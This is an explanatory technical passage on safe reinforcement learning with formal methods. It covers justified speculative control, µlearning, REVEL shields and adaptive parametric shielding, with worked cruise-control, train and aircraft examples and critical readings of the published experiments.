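VeriPhy's sandbox checks each decision only after the untrusted controller has made it, which suits a finished controller better than one that is still learning. A reinforcement learner has to try actions to learn their value, and early in training most of its choices are poor. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, therefore put the proved limits inside the learning loop. Their method, justified speculative control (JSC), restricts the learner to actions that pass the controller monitor as long as the observed motion fits the verified model. When the motion no longer fits, the learner may try any action. They tested JSC on adaptive cruise control, in which a car adjusts its speed to follow another car closely without hitting it.

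A car that brakes in every cycle stays within the proved safety limits but soon falls far behind the car in front, so the learner has to find which safe actions are useful.

Fulton and Platzer used Q-learning, one of the simplest methods of reinforcement learning. The learner keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. The entry estimates the total reward from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose the action earns the reward R and leads to the state s⁺. The learner then corrects the entry:

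`Q(s, a) := Q(s, a) + α (R + γ · max Q(s⁺, b) − Q(s, a))`

The maximum runs over all actions b, the discount factor γ shrinks future rewards, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. For example, suppose the old entry is 2, the reward is 1 and the best entry in the new state is 10. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the new estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and the entry moves halfway there, to 6. The formula contains no physics. The learner usually takes the action with the highest entry. Because it cannot learn the value of an action it never tries, it sometimes picks one at random instead, and on a real road that could kill someone.

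### The algorithm

JSC wraps two checks around the learner's choice:

```
1   prev := init;  curr := init;  last := none
2   while not done(curr):
3       if modelMonitor(prev, last, curr):
4           u := choose(actions that pass the controller monitor in curr)
5       else:
6           u := choose(all actions)
7       prev := curr;  last := u
8       curr := environment(prev, u)
9       update(prev, u, curr)
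```

Line 1 puts the system in its initial state. No action has happened yet and nothing has changed, so the model monitor passes in the first cycle. Line 2 repeats the cycle until the run reaches a final state. Line 3 checks whether the model allows the last change of state, given the last action. If it does, line 4 removes every action that fails the controller monitor, and the learner chooses among the rest. If not, line 6 lets the learner choose from the full list. Line 7 stores the current state and the chosen action for the next check. (The published listing never updates the stored action, so line 7 follows the paper's formal definition.) Line 8 carries out the action for one control cycle, on a machine or in a simulator, and reads the new state. Line 9 is the learning step, which for Q-learning is the correction to the table.

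ModelPlex derives both monitors from the verified model, as it did for the water tank. Line 4 needs at least one action that passes. If none does, the formal version of the algorithm ends the run, which is not an option for a moving car.

### The car-following envelope

In the cruise control model, r is the distance to the car in front and v is the rate at which r changes, so v = −4 means that the gap is shrinking by 4 units per second. The following car can brake, which raises v at the rate A, speed up, which lowers v at the rate B, or hold, which leaves v unchanged.

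```
brake   ≡  a := A
close   ≡  ?(r + vT − BT²/2 ≥ (v − BT)²/2A);  a := −B
hold    ≡  ?(v = 0);  a := 0
ctrl    ≡  (brake ∪ close ∪ hold);  c := 0
plant   ≡  r′ = v, v′ = a, c′ = 1  &  c ≤ T
```

(The published model omits the reset c := 0, without which a cycle could last longer than T.) The safety theorem is

`A > 0 ∧ B > 0 ∧ T > 0 ∧ r ≥ v²/2A  →  [(ctrl; plant)*] r ≥ 0`

The starting condition requires the gap to be large enough that full braking can stop it from shrinking before it reaches zero. The test in `close` is the counterpart of CESAR's condition for the train. It requires the distance left after T seconds of speeding up to cover the braking distance from the new relative speed.

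If A = 4, B = 2, T = 1 and v = −4, then after one second of speeding up, the gap has shrunk by 4 + 1 = 5 units and the relative velocity is −6. Braking from there takes 6²/8 = 4.5 units, so the controller monitor's threshold for accepting the action is a gap of 5 + 4.5 = 9.5 units. It accepts the action when the cars are 10 units apart, which leaves 5 units for braking, and rejects it when they are 9 units apart, which leaves only 4.

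The starting condition r ≥ v²/2A is also the loop invariant. The margin r − v²/2A is the distance left over after full braking. It stays constant while the car brakes, because its rate of change is v − vA/A = 0, and while the car holds at v = 0. While the car speeds up, the margin changes at the rate v(1 + B/A), so it grows if the gap is still widening and falls once the gap is shrinking. Its lowest value is therefore at the start or the end of the motion. The invariant ensures that the margin is non-negative at the start, and the test in `close` ensures that it is non-negative after a full cycle of length T, so it cannot become negative in between.

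The model assumes that the relative acceleration depends only on the follower, which is true if the car in front keeps a constant speed. If that car brakes at 3 while the follower brakes at 4, the relative acceleration is 1 instead of 4. The distance needed to bring the relative velocity v from −4 to 0 then grows from 2 units to 8.

### Why learning cannot break the proof

The main condition of the safety theorem for JSC is that the model describes the environment accurately. Fulton and Platzer define this to mean that, for every state s and every action that the verified controller permits in s, the environment's next state is one that the plant model can reach. The definition does not restrict what happens after a forbidden action.

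The theorem then takes any valid formula `init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe`, along with the monitors derived from it. If the environment is accurately modelled, every state the learner visits satisfies `safe`. The proof uses the loop invariant J and runs by induction over the learning steps:

1. The first state satisfies the initial conditions, which imply J. The model monitor passes because nothing has happened yet.
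2. Suppose J holds in the current state and the model monitor passes. The learner then chooses among actions that pass the controller monitor, so the verified controller could have made the same choice.
3. Since the environment is accurately modelled, the motion that follows is a possible motion of the plant model. The step as a whole is one run of `ctrl; plant`, which preserves J. The model monitor will pass again in the next cycle.
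4. J implies `safe`, so every state along the way is safe.

The argument depends only on `choose` returning a member of the set supplied to it. It does not depend on `update`, rewards, Q-tables or the quality of the learner's decisions. The guarantee therefore covers a blank table, a random exploratory action and a neural network halfway through training, and would even cover a learner optimized to crash. Fulton and Platzer extend the result to the policy extracted from the learner after training, provided a known-safe fallback policy is available.

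The theorem also contains no probabilities. In *Safe AI for CPS* (2018), Fulton and Platzer argue that a safety analysis should cover every possible disturbance, however unlikely, because a rare one may still occur during a long drive. A disturbance with a 5% chance in each cycle has a 99.4% chance of occurring at least once in 100 cycles.

Step 3 requires the model monitor to pass whenever the motion fits the model, but the stricter formulas that ModelPlex sometimes produces can raise false alarms. In VeriPhy, a false alarm from the plant monitor causes an unnecessary stop, whereas in JSC a false alarm lifts the proved limits on the learner even though the model is correct. Fulton and Platzer also assume that the learner observes the full state exactly. If the distance sensor were noisy, designers would first have to build tolerance for the noise into the model, as for the water tank, or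 the limits would rarely apply to the learner.

### Three experiments in a simulator

Fulton and Platzer built a simple cruise control simulator and divided its states into a grid so that a Q-table could hold them all. They trained one learner with JSC and one with ordinary Q-learning. After training, they ran each policy from every starting state except those where even full braking could not prevent a crash. In each run, the car either crashed, fell so far behind that it lost the leader, or followed steadily. In the second experiment, the simulator moved the cars 2 units closer together with a probability of 5%, which the verified model does not allow for. The table shows how many starting states led to each outcome.

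| Environment | Training steps | JSC: crash | JSC: falls behind | JSC: steady | Q-learning: crash | Q-learning: falls behind | Q-learning: steady |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As modelled | 1,000 | 0 | 12,559 | 289 | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| As modelled | 10,000 | 0 | 12,538 | 310 | 10,462 | 2,291 | 95 |
| As modelled | 100,000 | 0 | 12,375 | 473 | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| With errors | 1,000 | 3 | 12,539 | 306 | 10,950 | 1,745 | 153 |
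| With errors | 10,000 | 7 | 12,502 | 339 | 10,546 | 2,215 | 87 |
| With errors | 100,000 | 5 | 12,359 | 484 | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The theorem predicts the zeros in the first three rows, and Fulton and Platzer report that the JSC learner also entered no unsafe state during training. The other columns are less impressive. After 100,000 steps, the JSC policy lost the leader from 96% of the starting states and followed steadily from fewer than 4%.

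The paper's text misreports this result. Fulton and Platzer write that JSC fell behind significantly less often than ordinary Q-learning, but their table shows that it fell behind more than five times as often, in 12,375 runs against 2,284. JSC did produce more steady runs, 473 against 72, as the paper states, but ordinary Q-learning crashed from most starting states, so few of its runs could have ended in any other way. Among the runs that did not crash, ordinary Q-learning followed steadily in 3% and JSC in 4%. After 10,000 steps, the figures were 4% for ordinary Q-learning and 2% for JSC. The proved limits mainly caused cars to fall behind instead of crashing. These figures give little support to Fulton and Platzer's suggestion that JSC also learns more efficiently.

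Ordinary Q-learning is also a weak baseline here. It still crashed from 82% of the starting states after 100,000 steps, hardly better than after 1,000, so the comparison does not show how JSC would compare with a learning algorithm that performed well.

In the second experiment, JSC's policies crashed from at most 7 of the 12,848 starting states, and Fulton and Platzer attribute all of these crashes to the injected errors. In the worked example, a car that closes in from a distance of 10 ends the cycle 5 units from the leader with a relative velocity of −6, and it needs 4.5 units to brake. An error of 2 units would leave it only 3, so no action could prevent a crash. Such cases were probably rare because most of JSC's cars had fallen far enough behind to absorb an error.

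The third experiment changed the learner's goal after a failed model check. A monitor normally returns only true or false. Fulton and Platzer made it return a number that measures how far the observed state is from what the model allows, and they rewarded the learner for making that number small. For example, if the model predicts a distance of 5 and the sensor reads 3, the number is 2. This reward encourages the learner to return to states where the proof applies. The table compares the number of crashing states with and without it.

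| Perturbation | JSC | JSC with the extra reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 3 | 2 |
| 25% | 18 | 16 |
| 50% | 41 | 34 |

Slightly fewer crashes occurred with the reward at every level, but a difference of one, two or seven crashes could be due to chance, and the paper reports no repeated training runs. Fulton and Platzer call their experiments preliminary.

### Stop or speculate when the model fails

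When the observed motion contradicts the model, VeriPhy switches to the user's emergency code, which for most robots would stop the motors, while JSC switches to an unrestricted learner. Neither fallback has a safety proof. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer call JSC's behaviour outside the model a best effort. Their *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds that no existing formal method for learning, including JSC, gave formal guarantees once the modelling assumptions failed.

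The case for speculation is that a proof based on the wrong physics can rule out the action that would help. Platzer's talk slides, also titled *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, show a car that can brake, accelerate or turn. The model omits an obstacle, so an action that is safe in the model leads to a crash. On ice, full braking may lock the wheels, and the first sign is a gap that shrinks faster than predicted. An envelope that permits only full braking at that moment would rule out gentler braking or steering, either of which might prevent a crash. Some machines, such as aircraft in flight, also have no safe way to stop.

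However, a learner's table has no useful entries for states the learner has never visited. Its first choices there are close to guesses, and on a real road it may not get a second attempt. A simple fallback is at least predictable, and engineers can test it in advance.

Many alarms also have causes other than new physics. Suppose the cars are 9 units apart and the gap is shrinking at 4 units per second, as in the earlier example, and a brief sensor fault makes the model monitor fail. The learner is then allowed to speed up, which the controller monitor would have blocked. If it does, one second later the cars are 4 units apart with a relative velocity of −6. Even with full braking from then on, they collide at a relative speed of 2. The model was accurate throughout, and the proved limits would have prevented the collision if JSC had kept enforcing them.

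The limits may not return promptly either. The model monitor checks control and physics together, so an unverified action fails the check in the next cycle even if the car moves exactly as modelled. The learner stays unrestricted until it happens to choose an action that the envelope permits. When the check passes again, the loop invariant may still be false, and the controller monitor guarantees safety only if the invariant is true.

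Stopping is therefore the better default for a machine that can stop safely. Speculation makes more sense in a simulator, where crashes are harmless, or for a machine without a safe fallback. Designers can also restrict the choice in line 6, since JSC works with other methods of cautious learning. Fulton and Platzer treat unverified models as a last resort. Their 2019 method starts with several verified models so that a proved option is more likely to remain when one fails.

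### Limits that change during learning

Fixed limits can exclude good policies even when the model is right. At a distance of 9 and a relative velocity v of −4, the cruise control envelope does not allow the car to hold its speed, because it permits holding only at v = 0. Yet after one second of holding, the cars would still be 5 units apart, and the car would need only 2 units to brake. The learner has to brake anyway, which may be one reason so many of its cars fell behind.

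This gap is easy to close by replacing the test v = 0 with r + vT ≥ v²/2A. In the example, the new test lets the car hold its speed at any distance of 6 or more. The margin changes at a constant rate while the car holds its speed, so checking it at both ends of the cycle is enough for the proof. A tool such as CESAR could search for such tests automatically.

Other systems are harder to improve by hand. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, object to "one-size-fits-all" limits, which designers fix before training without knowing what the learner will attempt. Their own system, REVEL, updates the limits as the learner improves. It uses a shield, a simple verified policy that takes over when the learner's action might be unsafe. An inductive invariant φ accompanies the shield. This is a set of states that contains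 no unsafe state and that the system cannot leave while the shield is in control, even in the worst case the model allows. If f is the neural network and g the shield, the combined policy is

`if every possible next state after f(s) lies in φ, then f(s), else g(s)`

A network's action can therefore never take the system out of φ, and inside φ the shield can always keep it safe. REVEL starts from a hand-made shield and repeats three steps:

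1. It trains a neural network to imitate the current shield.
2. It improves the network by ordinary reinforcement learning. The shield and φ do not change, so the combined policy stays safe whatever happens to the network.
3. It builds a new shield that imitates the improved policy as closely as possible, and proves the new shield safe with a new φ.

The third step verifies the shield rather than the neural network. Verifying the network repeatedly during training was too slow at the time, and the best tools could not verify any of the benchmark networks within half an hour. REVEL's shields divide the state space into regions and apply a linear formula in each. To refine a shield, REVEL splits a region in two and adjusts the formula in each half towards the network's behaviour. After every adjustment, it moves the formula's coefficients back into a range that it has proved safe. The proof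 uses abstract interpretation, which computes a set that is sure to contain every reachable state and checks that this set contains no unsafe states.

A closer-fitting shield also helps the network learn, because it overrides the network less often. When the shield overrides the network, the outcome does not depend on the network's choice, so the network learns nothing useful from that step. Anderson and colleagues proved a bound on REVEL's performance loss compared with the best possible shield, and one term of the bound grows with the probability that the shield intervenes.

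They tested REVEL on ten simulated control problems against a version that never updated its shield and two standard learning methods, DDPG and CPO. DDPG received a penalty in its reward for each safety violation, while CPO tries to keep the expected cost of violations below a limit. REVEL outperformed the fixed-shield version on four of the ten problems, by a wide margin on two, and matched or beat DDPG on seven. During training, DDPG and CPO each violated the safety condition on eight problems.

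Anderson and colleagues' cruise control problem is harder than Fulton and Platzer's because the car in front may accelerate or brake at any time. DDPG averaged 4 violations per training run and CPO averaged 673. In the example the researchers plot, both final policies crashed into the car in front. The policy with the fixed shield slowed down first. REVEL's policy closed the gap faster, braked later and still avoided the crash.

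REVEL often takes far longer to train because it also has to update the shield. On eight of the ten problems, these updates took an average of 87% of the total time. In the slowest case they took nearly eight hours, compared with 72 minutes for training the network. For cruise control they took only 56 seconds, compared with 1,097 seconds for the network. The guarantees in these tests also covered only a limited period, whereas a proof in dL covers any number of cycles. The gain over a fixed shield would probably be smaller if that shield were as good as the model allows. For example, the cruise control invariant r ≥ v²/2A already includes every state with a shrinking gap from which the car can still avoid a crash, so only the tests on its actions could be improved.

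REVEL's new shields still depend on a worst-case model that stays fixed throughout training. If that model is too pessimistic, so are all the shields. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, address this by proving an envelope in dL that contains bounds on unknown quantities, then tightening the bounds with measurements while the machine runs. In one of their examples, a train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown constants. The envelope relies on the braking rate that the current bounds guarantee. Suppose a train is travelling at 20 m/s and its maximum commanded braking is 1 m/s². If θ is known only to be at least 0.5 and φ at most 0.1, the guaranteed braking rate is 0.4 m/s² and the train must allow 500 metres to stop. If measurements raise the lower bound on θ to 0.9 and reduce the upper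 bound on φ to 0.05, 235 metres are enough. Feng and colleagues require that tighter bounds never shrink the set of states that count as safe, so new information cannot leave the train in a state the envelope no longer covers. Because the measurements are noisy, an inferred bound may be wrong, so the safety guarantee holds only with a high probability that the designers choose in advance.

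## Learning when the physical model is wrong or incomplete

JSC's guarantee holds only if a single model, fixed in advance, describes the physics correctly. Fulton and Platzer concede in their slides for *Safe AI for CPS* that "Perfect, analyzable models don't exist!", and when JSC's model is wrong, its learner continues without any proved limits. Two later methods assume less. Fulton and Platzer's 2019 method starts with a list of verified models and needs only one to be right. Feng and colleagues' adaptive shields use a single model with unknown quantities and measure them while the machine runs.

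### From one proved model to a family

In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer produce the list with verification-preserving model updates. An update takes a dL formula and the tactic that proves it, and returns a new formula with its own proof tactic. The differential equations in a model are an assumption about the world, and the controller's tests follow from those equations and the safety condition, so an update can change the equations first and then adjust the tests and the proof to match.

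Take the cruise control model again, and suppose that the car's real acceleration is p times the commanded one. The update replaces v′ = a by v′ = pa. Braking now acts at the rate pA and speeding up at the rate pB, so the test for speeding up becomes

`r + vT − pBT²/2 ≥ (v − pBT)²/2pA`

and the loop invariant becomes r ≥ v²/2pA. Each value of p gives one member of the family, with its own controller monitor and model monitor.

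Other updates in the library make larger changes. One adds a disturbance term to the equations and tightens the controller's tests to allow for it. Another replaces a worst-case bound with a closer approximation. A third turns a stationary obstacle at (x, y) into one that moves in a circle, requires the controller to keep clear of the whole circle, and adds differential cuts about circular motion to the proof. (The paper gives the motion as x′ = −y, y′ = −x, which describes a hyperbola. For a circle, the second equation should be y′ = x.) The most ambitious update starts without a model, searches exhaustively for linear differential equations that fit recorded data, and derives a controller and a proof from them. These updates take considerable computation, so Fulton and Platzer recommend doing it before the machine starts.

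### Acting safely under every remaining model

The learning algorithm, model update learning or µlearning, keeps a set M of models that no observation has yet contradicted:

```
1   while not done(curr):
2       M := models in M whose model monitor accepts (prev, last, curr)
3       u := choose(actions that pass the controller monitor of every model in M)
4       prev := curr;  last := u
5       curr := environment(prev, u)
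6       update(prev, u, curr)
```

The first cycle skips line 2, because nothing has happened yet. As in JSC, `choose` and `update` can belong to any reinforcement learning method.

Suppose M contains p = 1 and p = 0.5, with A = 4, B = 2 and T = 1 as before. The cars are 10 units apart and v = −4. Speeding up needs a gap of 9.5 units if p = 1 and 10.75 units if p = 0.5. The current gap is too small for p = 0.5, so the car has to brake. One second later, the predicted values are a gap of 8 and v = 0 if p = 1, or a gap of 7 and v = −2 if p = 0.5. Measuring a gap of 8 and v = 0 removes p = 0.5 from M, and from then on only the limits for p = 1 apply.

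Line 3 has to check all the models because which one is stricter depends on the state. Keeping only the model with the weaker brakes would not give the same protection. When v = 0, speeding up needs a gap of 1.5 units if p = 1 but only 0.75 units if p = 0.5, because the more responsive car also closes the gap faster.

The safety theorem states that every state the learner visits is safe if the initial list contains a model that is accurate in the same sense as in JSC's theorem. The accurate model never contradicts an observation, so it never leaves M. Every chosen action therefore passes that model's controller monitor, and the induction from JSC's proof applies to that model alone. The other models on the list may be completely wrong, but they only make the learner more cautious until observations eliminate them.

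The definition of the learning process also requires every state to offer at least one action that is safe under all remaining models, but the algorithm does not ensure this. Suppose an aircraft meets another that may either climb or descend. If descending is safe only under the first model and climbing only under the second, each model alone allows a safe manoeuvre, but there is no action for line 3 of the algorithm to select. Designers have to rule out such cases when they list the models.

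### Choosing actions that tell the models apart

Eliminating wrong models early helps the learner, because a shorter list of models permits more actions. In the active version of µlearning, each model also predicts the next state for each action, and at a chosen rate the learner must choose an action for which the predictions differ. For the two cars at v = 0, holding the speed reveals nothing about p, because p times zero is zero for every p. Braking or speeding up would reveal p within one cycle. Line 3 still applies, so the learner never takes a risk to gain information.

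Fulton and Platzer prove that the probability of not ruling out a wrong model tends to zero if every state has a safe action that distinguishes the wrong model from the accurate one. For example, if one wrong model is left and the learner takes a distinguishing action with probability 0.1 at each step, the probability that the wrong model has not been ruled out after 50 steps is about 0.5%.

The proviso can fail, and they give a small example:

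```
((?t = 0; x := 1) ∪ x := 0);  x′ = F, t′ = 1
```

The candidates for F are 0, 5 and x. If the learner starts with `x := 0`, it can rule out F = 5, but x stays at 0 under both F = 0 and F = x. By the next cycle t is positive, so `x := 1` is no longer available and the learner can never distinguish those two candidates. Starting with `x := 1` would have separated all three. A learner that looks only one step ahead may count either action as a good experiment.

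The main test was a cruise control simulator with v′ = pa, in which p was constant within an episode but could change between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes of up to 100 steps, µlearning had no crashes and JSC had 204. µlearning also collected clearly more reward. JSC used a model that lacked p, so the test shows the benefit of having the right model on the list but gives little evidence of how easily designers would think of that model.

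In a second simulation, a car crossed an intersection with another car in it, then met a pedestrian who might stay on the pavement or step onto a crossing. Since a model refuted in the first task may be relevant in the second, the learner restores the full list of models whenever a task ends. This is safe only if every state in which one task can end is a safe starting state for the next. Fulton and Platzer report no figures for this test. They used a coarse, conservative version of the hybrid models in both simulations and translated the monitors into Python by hand.

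### A proof with unknown quantities

A list is a poor fit for a quantity that can take any value in a range, and it cannot hold every possible shape of a railway line. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* therefore leaves the unknowns in the proof as symbols. The plant may mention an unknown quantity, but the controller may mention only bounds on it, since the bounds are all that the computer will know. Feng and colleagues wrote a specification language for such models and a compiler that turns each specification into a set of dL formulas to prove:

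1. The invariant implies safety.
2. One cycle of control and motion preserves the invariant, for all values of the unknowns within the bounds.
3. Some action is available in every state that satisfies the invariant.
4. Tighter bounds never make the invariant false.
5. Every rule for computing a new bound from measurements is correct.

The case studies included 32 such formulas. KeYmaera X proved 27 of them automatically or with a trivial hint, and an experienced user needs less than an hour to prove each of the other five.

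The main example is a train that must stop before a point e on a track whose slope varies in an unknown way. Gravity adds an unknown acceleration f(x) at position x, which is positive where the track runs downhill. The train therefore moves according to x′ = v and v′ = a + f(x). Under the model's assumptions, f never exceeds a known limit F and changes by at most k per metre.

The simplest safe controller uses F everywhere. If the maximum braking rate is B = 4 m/s² and F = 2.5 m/s², the guaranteed deceleration is 1.5 m/s², so the controller must allow 300 metres to stop from 30 m/s. On level track, the train would need only 112.5 metres.

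A slope measurement describes only the place where the sensor took it, so the model includes a variable y, an upper limit on f at the train's current position. As the train moves, y grows at the rate kv, the fastest that f can grow. A new measurement can lower y. The train is certain to stop within the cautious 300 metres, and f cannot exceed y + 300k over that distance. The guaranteed braking rate is therefore at least B − (y + 300k), which gives a shorter stopping distance whenever y + 300k is below F. The proof covers every slope function that obeys the two assumptions, so nobody has to enumerate tracks.

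### Inferring bounds from noisy readings

Suppose the sensor reports f with a normally distributed error of standard deviation σ. The true value exceeds a reading by more than 5.6σ with a probability of only 10⁻⁸. A single reading ω, taken at a distance D from the current position, therefore gives the upper limit

`ω + kD + 5.6σ`

which is wrong with a probability of at most 10⁻⁸. If σ is large, this limit is useless. Averaging n independent readings divides the last term by √n, but it also brings in older readings from farther away, which raises the middle term.

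Feng and colleagues tested two settings in which this trade-off has opposite solutions. On a smooth track with a noisy sensor, k = 0.00001 per second squared and σ = 1 m/s². On an uneven track with a precise sensor, k = 0.002 and σ = 0.001. Suppose the train travels at 30 m/s, takes one reading per second, and all readings come out at or around zero. The distances it must allow for stopping are then:

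| Readings used | Smooth track, noisy sensor | Uneven track, precise sensor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 300 m | 300 m |
| Newest only | 300 m | 133 m |
| Average of the last 20 | 164 m | 159 m |

On the smooth track, one reading gives a limit of 5.6, which is worse than the known F = 2.5, but averaging 20 readings lowers the limit to about 1.26. On the uneven track, the newest reading is almost exact, and older readings mainly add uncertainty about how the slope has changed since.

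The specification leaves open which readings to combine and how much error probability to accept, just as a control envelope leaves the action open. A second learned policy, the inference policy, makes these choices. A bad choice can reduce performance but cannot invalidate the bounds. In the tests, using all new readings at every step gave a return of 9.6 on the uneven track and 6.4 on the smooth one. Using batches collected over 20 steps gave 8.5 and 8.7, and the learned policy gave 9.1 on both. Feng and colleagues say the learned policy matched the better fixed rule in each setting, although it was slightly behind on the uneven track.

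The inference policy can take into account where and when the sensor took a reading, but it must choose how to use the reading without access to its value. Otherwise it could take many readings and keep the one that gives the lowest limit. If each of 20 readings has a 5% chance of giving a false limit, the lowest limit has a 64% chance of being false. The shield also never reuses a reading in a later cycle, because the first use may have changed where the train went, and a choice based on the train's new position could then depend indirectly on the reading's value. It can still carry an old limit forward, without increasing the chance of error, by adding k for every metre travelled.

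### Spending the probability of error

Designers first choose a safety budget, the highest probability of failure they will accept. Whenever the shield infers a bound statistically, it subtracts that bound's error probability from the budget. If too little is left, it skips the inference and keeps the old bounds. A budget of 10⁻⁷ allows ten inferences with an error probability of 10⁻⁸ each. The probability that any bound is wrong is at most the sum of these error probabilities, so all the bounds are correct throughout the run with a probability of at least one minus the budget. If they are all correct, the dL proof guarantees that every state is safe.

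The budget covers a whole run of any length. Once it is used up, the envelope stops widening, but the machine can keep running indefinitely at no further risk. The risks of separate runs add up. With a budget of 10⁻⁷ per episode, 10,000 training episodes have a combined limit of one in a thousand, and a fleet that made a billion trips could have 100 failures without contradicting the theorem.

Aircraft collision avoidance can have a tight error budget, 10⁻⁷ in Feng and colleagues' simulation. If the other aircraft follows the rules of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system, it will not accelerate towards the controlled aircraft's altitude, and a gentler manoeuvre is enough. Otherwise, the shield has to treat it as an adversary. In the simulation, a radio call and an analysis of the flight path give independent evidence of compliance, and each wrongly identifies an aircraft as compliant with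 a probability of 10⁻⁴. Either test alone would exceed the budget a thousandfold, but the probability that both are wrong is 10⁻⁸, which is within the budget. Each test also misses a compliant aircraft 10% of the time, so both succeed in 81% of encounters with compliant aircraft. In the rest, the controlled aircraft keeps to the more drastic manoeuvre.

The case studies compared an adaptive shield with an unshielded learner and with a fixed shield that ignored the inferred bounds. The learner with the fixed shield still received those bounds as inputs, so any difference between the two shielded learners comes from the width of the envelope. The table gives average returns after training, from three training runs each.

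| Case study | Unshielded | Adaptive shield | Fixed shield | Crashes in unshielded training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train on one fixed hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Varying tracks, uneven | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Varying tracks, smooth | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
| Robot looking for a bridge | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft encounter | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

Neither shield allowed a crash, in training or afterwards. Shielding added less than 15% to the training time. The adaptive shield recovered most of the return lost with the fixed shield, except on the fixed hill, where it recovered about half.

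Learning matters most in the bridge example. A robot has to cross a river at night without knowing where the bridge is, and it can measure the bridge's position only when it is within five metres and its lamp is on. The shield lets it cross only at a point that would be on the bridge wherever the bridge lies within the current bounds. The bridge is two metres wide, so such a point exists only once the bounds are at most two metres apart. The robot never crossed with the fixed shield, but with the adaptive one it learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge.

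The fixed hill is a weaker demonstration. The sensor's error there never exceeded 0.3 m/s², and the shield combined readings in batches of about 20 using Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on averages. For 20 readings and an error probability of one in a million, that inequality adds a margin of 0.35 m/s². Adding 0.3 m/s² to a single reading would have given a tighter limit that is certain to hold and uses none of the probability budget. When errors have a firm limit, designers should try the certain bound first, as Mitsch and Platzer did with their interval-carrying monitor.

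The learners took more risks when their budgets were larger. In the aircraft simulation, raising the budget per episode from 10⁻⁷ to 0.1 increased the return from 6.6 to 10.1, still without a crash. On the smooth track, there were an average of 124 crashes in training with a budget of 0.1 and none with budgets of 10⁻⁵ or less. The 124 crashes are consistent with the theorem, which would have allowed 400 over the 4,000 or more training episodes.

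### When the safety condition changes

In the bridge example, the robot knows how it moves but not which places are safe. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of problem without statistics. The robot's equations of motion are known and the obstacles are stationary, but the robot sees only a small square around itself, so its safety condition changes whenever an obstacle comes into view.

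They divide the square into grid cells and, for each cell, compute in advance a shield that avoids only that cell. At runtime, they combine the shields of all cells occupied by obstacles. Their coarsest grid has 400 cells, so preparing a shield for every arrangement of obstacles would have required 2⁴⁰⁰ computations. Preparing the 400 shields took about three minutes. In 70 random navigation tasks, combining them was up to five times as fast as computing a new shield at every step.

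Combining the shields starts with the actions that every shield permits, as in line 3 of µlearning. This can leave a state with no action, even though each shield alone permitted one. Corsi and colleagues therefore delete such states, then delete any action that could lead to a deleted state, and repeat until every remaining state has an action. µlearning only assumes that a common action exists, but a similar computation could check this assumption for a family of models before the machine starts.

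Newly discovered obstacles can also shrink the safe region, which new knowledge must not do under Feng and colleagues' fourth condition. Corsi and colleagues avoid the problem by treating everything outside the visible square as an obstacle. The robot can then stay safely inside the square indefinitely, and it keeps its old shield until a new one covers its current position. However, the robot sometimes gets stuck, and the safety guarantee fails if an obstacle moves.

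### When the truth lies outside the assumed class

µlearning's guarantee is certain, but only if the truth is on the list. Feng and colleagues accept a small probability of error and in return cover a whole range of values or functions. For most machines, the chance that a hand-made list omits the truth is probably much greater than 10⁻⁷, so the probabilistic guarantee will often be the more useful one. It needs an assumption that µlearning does not, namely that the sensor's errors are independent and follow the stated distribution. µlearning instead takes each reading as exact, unless the designers have built a tolerance into the models.

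Suppose the list contains p = 1 and p = 0.5, but the real value is 0.73. After one second of braking from v = −4, the relative velocity is −1.08, where the models predicted 0 and −2. Both monitors reject the reading, which leaves M empty. Every action then passes "every model in M" because M contains no models, so the published algorithm lets the learner do anything, just as JSC does after a violation. Designers can at least treat an empty list as an alarm and switch to a fallback controller. They can also add a disturbance term to each model so that together the models cover all the values in between, though this narrows the envelopes.

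A wrong model gives no such warning as long as it fits every observation. A pedestrian who has stood still for ten seconds fits the model of a stationary obstacle. If no model on the list allows for a sudden step into the road, the first contradictory reading may come too late to avoid a collision.

A single faulty reading can also remove the accurate model, and line 2 never restores a model. The same happens if the physics changes, for example if the car reaches an icy stretch and p falls from 1 to 0.5. Restoring the whole list at that point does not restore the guarantee, because the gap may already be too short. At v = −4, braking takes 2 units if p = 1 and 4 units if p = 0.5, so a gap of 3 units is safe before the ice but too short on it.

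Feng and colleagues' shield can also tighten its bounds but never loosen them. Suppose a train travels at 30 m/s on level track with a commanded braking rate of 4 m/s², and measurements on dry rails have shown that it achieves at least 90% of that rate. The shield uses a stopping distance of 125 metres. If rain reduces the percentage to 50%, the train needs 225 metres, but the shield still uses 125. The model treats the percentage as a constant, so the theorem does not cover this case.

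Feng and colleagues' algorithm also has no model monitor to detect the discrepancy. Collecting more data makes a constant sensor error more dangerous. On the smooth track, the average of 20 readings has a margin of about 1.26 m/s², enough to cover the error of a sensor that always reads 0.6 m/s² too low. With 100 readings, the margin shrinks to about 0.56 m/s², and the same sensor produces a false bound more than half the time, although the budget records an error probability of 10⁻⁸.

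Some of these failures would be detectable. After the rain, new measurements could show that the train's braking was at most 60% of the commanded rate, while the old lower bound was still 90%. Such a contradiction would be extremely unlikely if the assumptions were true, so designers could treat it as a reason to brake at once. The check would stop working when the budget ran out, because the shield would no longer infer new bounds to compare with the old ones.

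## Learning from camera images: proofs over detected objects

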